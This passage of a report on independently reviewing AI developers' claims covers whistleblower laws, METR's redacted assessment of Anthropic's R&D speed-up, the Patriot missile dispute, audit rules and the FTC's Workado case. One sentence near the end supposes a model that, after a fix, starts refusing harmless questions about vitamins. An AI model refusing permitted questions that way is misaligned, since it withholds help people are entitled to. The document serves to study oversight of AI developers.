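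OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. He also said that it was improving its security and monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. There is some evidence that OpenAI holds back models, because in the same week it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But the Hugging Face hack happened during development, so stopping a launch would not have prevented it. Pusateri also didn't address Robinson's point about the lack of staff from other high-risk industries.

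Robinson's resignation isn't evidence that any particular safety report was false, and press accounts of his essay don't mention any figure he thought was wrong. He isn't the first to complain, though. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of another OpenAI safety team in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat", according to Fortune (2024). Anyone reviewing OpenAI's safety reports should ask how long the internal reviewers had with each draft and what changed because of their review.

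### Protected ways to object

An employee who resigns loses access to the evidence, so reviewers should ideally be able to object safely while they still work at the company. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observes that they gave few details. The lack of detail makes their concerns hard to assess, but one would also expect it if the agreements were working. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that April, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' vested shares.

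A good written policy may not be enough. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to those who use it, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

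The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An internal reviewer who has reasonable cause to believe that a risk report contains such a statement can therefore go to the attorney general.

These protections don't cover every reliability claim. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who thinks the company inflated a model's score on medical questions would usually have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who takes concerns to a newspaper.

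An anonymous channel is of little use to a very small team. If only two people reviewed a risk report, as at Anthropic in 2025, managers could easily guess who had complained. Giving each reviewer the right to publish a signed dissent with the report would suit such a team better, provided the company couldn't edit the dissent.

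## Settling disagreements over an estimate

A developer who claims an error rate of 2% and a reviewer who measures 3.6% may both have calculated correctly. They may have counted different things, used different data, analysed the data differently, or started from different beliefs about what was likely. Each cause needs a different remedy, so the two sides should identify the cause before they argue about who is right. Averaging the two rates is a poor solution, because they may measure different things, in which case the average measures neither.

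### Finding the cause of the gap

Definitions are the easiest thing to check. Each side writes its claim as one sentence, including the quantity, period, unit and baseline, and shows it to the other. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows why this is worth doing. On one reading, "4x" means Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff got four hours of work done in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. Saying only that staff write code four times as fast is a much weaker claim.

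If the definitions match, the two sides exchange data, and each runs its own method on the other's. Suppose the developer and the reviewer each have 500 questions and their own way of grading answers:

| | Developer's questions | Reviewer's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's grading | 2.0% wrong | 2.4% wrong |
| Reviewer's grading | 3.2% wrong | 3.6% wrong |

Switching to the reviewer's grading adds 1.2 points on either set of questions, while switching to the reviewer's questions adds 0.4. Grading therefore accounts for three-quarters of the gap, and the two sides should review together the answers they graded differently. Collecting more questions would be a waste of time, because the 0.4 points amount to two answers in 500, which could easily be chance.

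A developer that won't hand over its data can run the reviewer's code itself and send back the results. The reviewer has to trust the developer to run it properly, but can at least learn whether the method changes the estimate.

Any remaining disagreement usually comes from what people believed before they saw the evidence. Suppose two people see a test result that is three times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. One who began 80% sure that the model was dangerous should end up 92% sure, and one who began 20% sure should end up 43% sure. They still disagree, though neither has made a mistake. They can publish their starting and final estimates so readers can see how much of the disagreement comes from the test.

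The final report should give a range and the assumption behind each end of it. "Between 2% and 3.6%, depending mainly on whether a missing warning counts as an error" is more useful to a customer than a single figure of 2.8%.

### Had AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's research?

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in that version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would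 have been more informative than "less than two".

METR is right about the wording. The public sentence was true by that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%. A reader of the public report would have wrongly assumed that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling.

The number matters because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to it. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company's policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's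 Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because the threshold is set at exactly 2, a small difference between rough estimates has become a disagreement about whether Anthropic has reached a danger level.

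### METR's estimate of 1.9

METR published its own estimate the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

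Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the evidence came from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

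The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. An index like this also needs an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, since a few extra points on a very hard test may represent a bigger advance than many points on an easy one. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

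METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the early scores were too low, 1.4 is probably the better estimate.

Both figures are ratios, so a faster earlier pace lowers them even if recent progress stays the same. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post that redraws METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 then implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. If the earlier pace were 21 points a year, the same recent progress would give a ratio of 1.4.

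Some evidence suggests that the industry's earlier pace was faster. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in mid-to-late 2024, near the start of METR's baseline period. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. The writer asks why Anthropic's speedup wasn't the same one-off gain from training models to reason, arriving a year later.

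The public data can't show how much of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress was due to AI. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. So Anthropic may have begun by catching up with OpenAI and then kept up the new pace with AI's help. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

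Anthropic's own estimates also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that an earlier Anthropic system card gave about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. He thinks one could still argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models make this much harder to believe. However, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fits the data well.

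| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate, before recent internal models | About 1.7 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the new trend starting ten weeks after an early Mythos version | 1.69 |

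All of these analyses show some acceleration, but they don't establish a doubling. News coverage left out most of that uncertainty. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

### Faster benchmark progress and faster research

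METR's 1.9 doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", because the two figures measure different things. In August, Anthropic was comparing the pace of its research with what the pace would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared recent benchmark progress with past progress, so hiring more researchers would raise its ratio even if AI contributed nothing. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace of benchmark progress to about 1.7 times the old one. The dates also differ, since METR's estimate describes October.

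Nor does doubling benchmark progress mean doubling the speed of research. Cotra separates two sources of progress, better methods and more computing power for training. Measured as growth rates, they add up:

$$\text{capability growth} = \text{growth from better methods} + \text{growth from more training compute}$$

Suppose training compute and better methods each used to contribute half of total growth. If total growth doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, the contribution from better methods has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total rate. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, their contribution has to rise to 2.5 times its old level. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

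Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, discovering better methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She thinks the required increase in labour may now be about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

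The same benchmark trend can therefore support "twice as fast", "three times as fast" or "ten times as fast", depending on whether the speaker means capabilities, methods or labour. The labour figure also depends heavily on the model used to calculate it. If labour mattered more than computing power, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would take about five times as much labour instead of nine.

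Cotra notes that ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that in October the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR rightly gave the polls little weight because people voted with emoji after little thought. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

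Counting lines of code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless assumed that the quality of each line had not changed, and argued that the increase implied coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions before the assessment began.

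Benchmark scores can also rise faster without an increase in research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The AECI covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that someone can check, so it is a weak measure of how well a model decides which experiment to try next.

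Prior expectations varied widely. Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration. This makes METR's conclusion somewhat more persuasive, since its staff were not looking to confirm what they already believed.

### The redacted evidence

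The redaction terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR writes that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that could help competitors move faster.

METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the withheld details could show other laboratories how to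 make faster progress.

Anthropic's reason is plausible for details of its algorithms, but it also means readers cannot check METR's basis for the most important judgement, that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. They can still compare public models' scores, refit METR's graph as dprkay did, and look for the change in Anthropic's trend on the ordinary Epoch index, where nostalgebraist says it is visible.

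Anthropic had asked for similar trust before. When Claude Mythos Preview improved unusually quickly, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by Forecasting AI Futures, reports that Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic did give external reviewers more detail.

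When readers have to rely on a reviewer's judgement, the reviewer's conflicts of interest matter more. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Showing the redacted evidence to a second body and publishing whether it agrees can also reduce the need for trust. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having, and wants Congress to see the full version.

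### Patriot missiles in the Gulf War

During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used Patriot missiles to defend Israel and Saudi Arabia against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to the campaign group POGO, the US Army claimed early on that 96% of engagements succeeded. The Patriot's project manager later claimed success against 70% of the Scuds. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, examined the later claim in *Operation Desert Storm*, its testimony of April 7, 1992, and found that the two main documents behind the 70% figure did not support it.

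Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified on the same day (Postol, 1992). He had collected news footage of roughly 30% of the engagements. He argued that in one of them, a Patriot homed in on a piece of the Scud's fuel tank while the warhead fell and exploded on the ground about 11 seconds later. The engagement was a success if success means hitting part of a Scud, but not if it means destroying the warhead. If success means protecting a city, the answer depends on where the warhead landed.

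Postol concluded that the Patriots had destroyed no Scud warheads and had not reduced the damage in the areas they defended. He relied heavily on 140 videos, according to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992). POGO also cites scientists who pointed out that damage to buildings in Israel tripled after the Patriots arrived. That comparison uses another definition of success and is hard to interpret without knowing how many Scuds fell, and where, before and after the Patriots arrived.

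The success rate also depends on the unit counted. Postol and his colleague George Lewis analysed 33 intercept attempts in 18 engagements in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993). An attempt was one Patriot fired at one Scud, and an engagement was all the attempts against the same Scud. If exactly one Patriot had destroyed each of the 18 Scuds, the success rate would have been 100% by engagement but 55% by attempt.

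In September 1992, the GAO published a longer report, also titled *Operation Desert Storm*, that graded the evidence. Only about 9% of engagements had strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed its target, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments embedded in it. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot came close.

| Basis for counting a success | Success rate |
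|---|---|
| Strong evidence only | About 9% |
| Strong or weaker evidence | About 25% |
| Project manager's assessment | 70% |
| Army's early claim | 96% |

The 9% is the share of engagements in which someone could show that the Patriot worked. The actual success rate may be higher, because some engagements may have succeeded without leaving good evidence. The Army had not collected the performance data needed to tell, so the GAO concluded that nobody could say precisely how well the Patriot had performed. The Army's claim was therefore unsupported, but not necessarily false.

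The Army's assessment of the Patriot missile depended heavily on how it filled gaps in its evidence. In a study for Congress's research service, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, Hildreth (1992) lists "negative proof" among the Army's assumptions. The term usually means treating a lack of contrary evidence as proof. For example, if nobody found a crater, an analyst might conclude that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead, even though the warhead could have landed where nobody searched.

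Robert Stein, a manager at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, published a rebuttal of an earlier article by Postol, and the Army's White Sands Missile Range did its own analysis of the network footage. GAO reviewed both. News video has obvious limits. A camera that records 30 frames a second will miss most of a very fast collision, since an object moving at two kilometres a second travels about 67 metres between frames. Clouds hid some engagements, and some camera crews started filming late or turned away early.

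Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, a group of outside physicists, later reviewed the debate in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. They found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and those based on the videos. They also examined the technical objections to the video analysis in detail and found them largely unconvincing. Their review makes the Army's high figures very hard to defend, though it can't show what happened in engagements that nobody filmed.

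Postol's conclusion and the GAO's 9% may be compatible. Fragments in a Scud show that a Patriot hit it, but not necessarily that the Patriot destroyed the warhead. Even if none of the 18 filmed engagements destroyed a warhead, the true rate could be as high as 15%, by the same calculation reviewers use when a model passes every test. This assumes the filmed engagements were typical, which is uncertain because of the clouds.

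### Agreeing on a test in advance

Postol and the Army were arguing about a war that was already over. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on a test before either side knows the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method as an alternative to rounds of angry replies in journals. It works roughly like this:

1. Each side writes down what it expects and what result would change its mind.
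2. The two sides agree on the definitions, the data and the analysis.
3. A neutral person runs the test or supervises it, and rules on disputes about procedure.
4. The two sides publish the result together, whatever it is. Each can add its own interpretation.

Before the next year's models are released, Anthropic and METR could agree on the baseline period, the list of benchmarks, the assumption about task difficulty and the rule for including internal models. They would then add each new model's score as it arrived. Agreeing on the method first would prevent either side from later choosing between estimates of 1.4 and 1.9 according to which it preferred.

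The two sides would also need to check that the test could distinguish between their predictions. Suppose Anthropic expected a ratio of 1.8 and METR expected 2.2. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, almost any likely result would be compatible with both. Shrinking the margin of error from about 0.65 to 0.2 would take roughly ten times as much independent data, and Anthropic doesn't build enough models for that. The test could more easily settle a dispute between someone who expected no acceleration and someone who expected a tripling.

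The method also fails when one side controls the evidence and won't share it, or when nobody recorded the evidence. It can't settle a disagreement about values. A neutral judge's count of hits on fuel tanks won't change the mind of someone who thinks a missile defence succeeds only if it protects civilians. The losing side can also argue afterwards that the test was unfair, although its own written prediction makes this more embarrassing.

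Opponents can agree on a bad test. If Anthropic and METR both trusted a benchmark whose answers had leaked into the training data, they could settle their dispute and both be wrong. The two sides should ask someone with no stake in either estimate to look for such problems before the test begins.

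## Publishing the findings and checking what the developer does

Readers need to know exactly what a reviewer's verdict covers, and somebody has to check whether the developer acts on it. A headline such as "Independent reviewers confirm that the assistant is accurate" omits which version the reviewers tested, what the developer refused to show them and who paid for the work.

### What the report should contain

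The first page of a review can answer most of these questions in a short table. This one is for an invented review of the assistant with the claimed 2% error rate:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The first answer to a customer's question contains a false statement at most 2% of the time |
| Version and dates | 1 November release, default settings, tested November 10–21 |
| Access given | 3,000 questions picked at random from last quarter's consumer accounts |
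| Access refused | Questions from business accounts, about a fifth of the total |
| Method | Two people graded each answer and a third settled disagreements |
| Result | 87 wrong answers, or 2.9% (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 3.6%) |
| Verdict | False for consumer accounts, not checkable for all customers together |
| Redactions | The developer removed two sample conversations to protect privacy, with no effect on the verdict |
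| Conflicts of interest | One reviewer did paid work for the developer in 2024 and graded no answers |
| Developer's reply | 30 of the 87 errors were trivial, such as a wrong opening time |

The refused access affects the verdict. If the assistant made no mistakes for business customers, its overall error rate would be about 2.3%, with an interval from 1.9% to 2.8%, so the developer's claim about all its customers could still be true. A reviewer who didn't mention the refusal might have called the whole claim false.

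The developer's reply is useful too. Without the 30 trivial errors, the rate falls to 1.9%. The claim covered any false statement, so the verdict stands, but a customer who doesn't care about wrong opening times may be satisfied with the lower rate. The reviewer should print the reply in full and respond to it. If the developer points out a real mistake, the reviewer should correct the report and keep the old version available, as METR did with its reviews of Anthropic.

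The methods section should let someone else repeat the work. The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) counts reproducibility as part of scientific rigour. A reviewer who wants to keep the questions secret for the next test can still publish the grading instructions, the code and a few sample questions.

Readers need to know why a developer redacted something and how the redaction affects the conclusion. New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to describe and justify what they remove from the safety documents they must publish. But a justification such as "trade secret" doesn't help readers judge whether the missing paragraph would have changed the conclusion. The reviewer should make that judgment, because only someone who has read the paragraph can.

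Conflicts of interest are harder to list completely. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. He argues that the rules miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and are lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. They also let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times the evaluator's salary during the evaluation. A gap in a rule doesn't show that any reviewer exploited it, so he goes too far in concluding that the rules cover up evaluations that are "clearly captured". But his list is a good checklist for the conflicts section.

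### Do developers act on what reviewers find?

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, four researchers led by Stephen Casper looked for public evidence that such evaluations matter. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

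Most of those findings didn't call for a response. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a potentially credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. They found that 179 findings met the criteria they had set in advance for significant risk. For each of these, they checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

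For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response of this kind.

A company that fixed a problem without mentioning the evaluator would count as not having responded, so the result does not show that AI companies ignore 86% of safety findings. The company might have had good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a new safeguard can help people get round it. It might have already known about the problem, or fixed it along with many others in the next model. Companies had also had only about three months to respond publicly to findings from August 2026.

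In the study, companies documented a response to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. That is a minimum, and the true share could be much higher. If companies had also fixed half of the other 154 problems without documenting it, they would have dealt with 57% of the total.

The researchers word their conclusion to allow for this, writing that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. Even this narrow conclusion reflects badly on the developers, because a hospital or bank that reads about a dangerous flaw in a model usually can't find out whether the flaw is still there. A developer could publish a list of outside findings, each marked "fixed", "not fixed" or "disputed", which would reveal very little to an attacker.

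Governments did little with the findings either. The Belfer Center study found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. The researchers also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures, modelled on those industries, for responding to findings, fixing the problems and verifying the fixes.

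### Which reviews the law requires

Three American states and the European Union now have rules on how developers assess catastrophic or "systemic" risks. Only Illinois and the EU code provide for outside review.

| Rules | Who must be reviewed | By whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nobody, but large developers must publish their own risk assessments | Developers must disclose any outside evaluators they used | $1 million per violation |
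| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Large developers, every year | An independent auditor | As in New York |
| EU code of practice | Models with systemic risk, if the developer has signed the code | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

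The three states define a large developer in nearly the same way, as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A developer whose models all took less computing to train falls outside the definition, even if those models are very capable.

California does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. A developer's reports must include the results of its risk assessments and the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, but not until 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's bill, as introduced, also required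 outside auditors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither requirement made it into the final laws.

Like SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly relied on a weak test might escape a penalty, even if a reviewer later showed that its claim was wrong. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so a reviewer who finds a false statement has to persuade that office to bring a case.

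### The Illinois audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is the first state law to require an independent audit. The first audits are due from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, has the developer choose and pay the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the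 auditor to read the material on site and can restrict note-taking.

The audit report has to cover the following:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power
- the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
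- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The bill requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. This is a good start, but the bill guarantees state officials only a redacted copy too, and it doesn't require a list of what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

An Illinois audit is mainly a check on compliance. An auditor could find that a developer wrote a safety framework, followed it and published everything on time, without deciding whether its models are safe. But the auditor has to check compliance with the whole section of the bill that requires the audit, and that section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A conscientious auditor should therefore ask whether a published claim of "very low" risk is misleading, which takes much more work than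 checking that the document containing it exists. Auditors who want less work will probably read the duty more narrowly, unless the attorney general objects.

A $1 million penalty is small for the companies the law covers, at most 0.2% of their annual revenue. A developer can be fined for skipping its audit, but not for a critical audit report alone. However, the attorney general could use the report as evidence that the developer had broken its own safety framework, which is a violation.

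### The European code

The EU code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by demanding information or recalling a model.

Developers that sign the code must bring in independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one it can use as a reference, or if it can't find suitable evaluators. The second exception is understandable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer might meet its conditions simply by offering terms that suitable evaluators won't accept.

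Under the code, an evaluator is "independent external" only if it doesn't depend on the developer for money, operations or management and is free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions. A large accounting firm could probably take a fee from the developer and still qualify, but a small laboratory that got most of its income from one developer probably couldn't.

Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models after release, including versions with minimal safeguards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith, and must normally let them publish within 30 business days. These protections could matter more than the rules on testing before release to an academic whose account might otherwise be suspended.

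Outsiders may still see little of the results. Developers send their full safety reports to the Commission's AI Office, but the code requires them to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### What happened to Workado

None of these rules covers an ordinary claim about accuracy, such as a chatbot's error rate on tax questions. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against such a claim under a general ban on deceptive business practices.

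Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate on all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model behind the tool was trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic text written by AI, the tool was right about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

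The 53% figure, like any other, needs restating. The official analysis applies it to "non-academic AI-generated text", while the FTC's press release applies it to "general-purpose content". If the testers used only AI-written text, 53% is the share the tool correctly identified, and it does not show how often the tool mislabelled human writing as AI-generated. A student or job applicant accused of using AI would care most about that error rate.

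The FTC alleged that Workado's 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked the evidence for it when it made the claim. The FTC therefore did not have to prove that the claim was false. A regulator may also be able to use a review that shows only that a developer's evidence is inadequate.

Workado settled, as Pieces Technologies did in Texas, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's order became final on August 28, 2025, and does not include a fine. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence. Within a day of making such a claim, it must describe the evidence on its website. It also had to email customers about the settlement and must send the FTC compliance reports. With some exceptions, the order lasts 20 years.

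The order is lenient about past conduct, since a company could profit from a false claim for years and then just agree to stop. However, breaking a final FTC order can lead to civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The duty to publish the evidence alongside the claim would also be a good rule for developers that have done nothing wrong.

### Keeping a list of recommendations

A regulator can demand compliance reports, but a private reviewer has to arrange any follow-up in the original agreement. The simplest method is a public list with a deadline for each recommendation. For the assistant, it might look like this in March:

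| Recommendation | Deadline | Developer's reply | Reviewer's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the definition of an error | December 15 | Done | Confirmed on December 16 |
| Stop giving wrong doses for medicines | January 31 | Model changed | Retest found 4 wrong doses in 200 new questions |
| Allow tests on business accounts | February 28 | Refused because of customers' contracts | Still open |

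The last two columns need to be separate because a developer can change the model without fixing the problem. The reviewer should update the list on the agreed dates even if the developer doesn't reply. Casper and his colleagues had to search for companies' responses to 179 findings, but they could have counted the responses if lists like this one had existed.

Customers and independent researchers will find other faults between reviews. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, points out that outside researchers can respond quickly to new problems, while policy discussions often focus on tests that the company or its contractors run before release. The reviewer can add confirmed reports from outsiders to the same list.

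### Retesting a fix

A retest needs new questions, because a developer that has seen the questions that exposed a fault may have corrected those answers and little else. Passing the old questions is therefore weak evidence of a fix, but the reviewer should still run them, because a model that fails them again clearly hasn't been fixed.

Small retests are easy to pass by luck. Suppose the assistant gave a wrong dose in 10% of answers about medicines. Even if the developer changed nothing, the assistant would have a 12% chance of answering 20 new questions without a mistake, but only about a 0.2% chance of answering 60. Sixty answers without a mistake would therefore be good evidence of an improvement, though by the 3/n rule the error rate could still be as high as 5%.

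The reviewer should also repeat part of the original test, since a fix can cause new problems. A model trained to be careful about doses might start refusing to answer harmless questions about vitamins.

### When a new version makes the review out of date

Developers may replace a model within months and go on quoting the old review. The state laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its safety framework. The reviewer should therefore write an expiry rule into the review. For an accuracy claim, the verdict could lapse when the developer changes the model, its standing instructions, its tools or its default settings. It could also lapse after six months, because customers' questions change even when the model doesn't.

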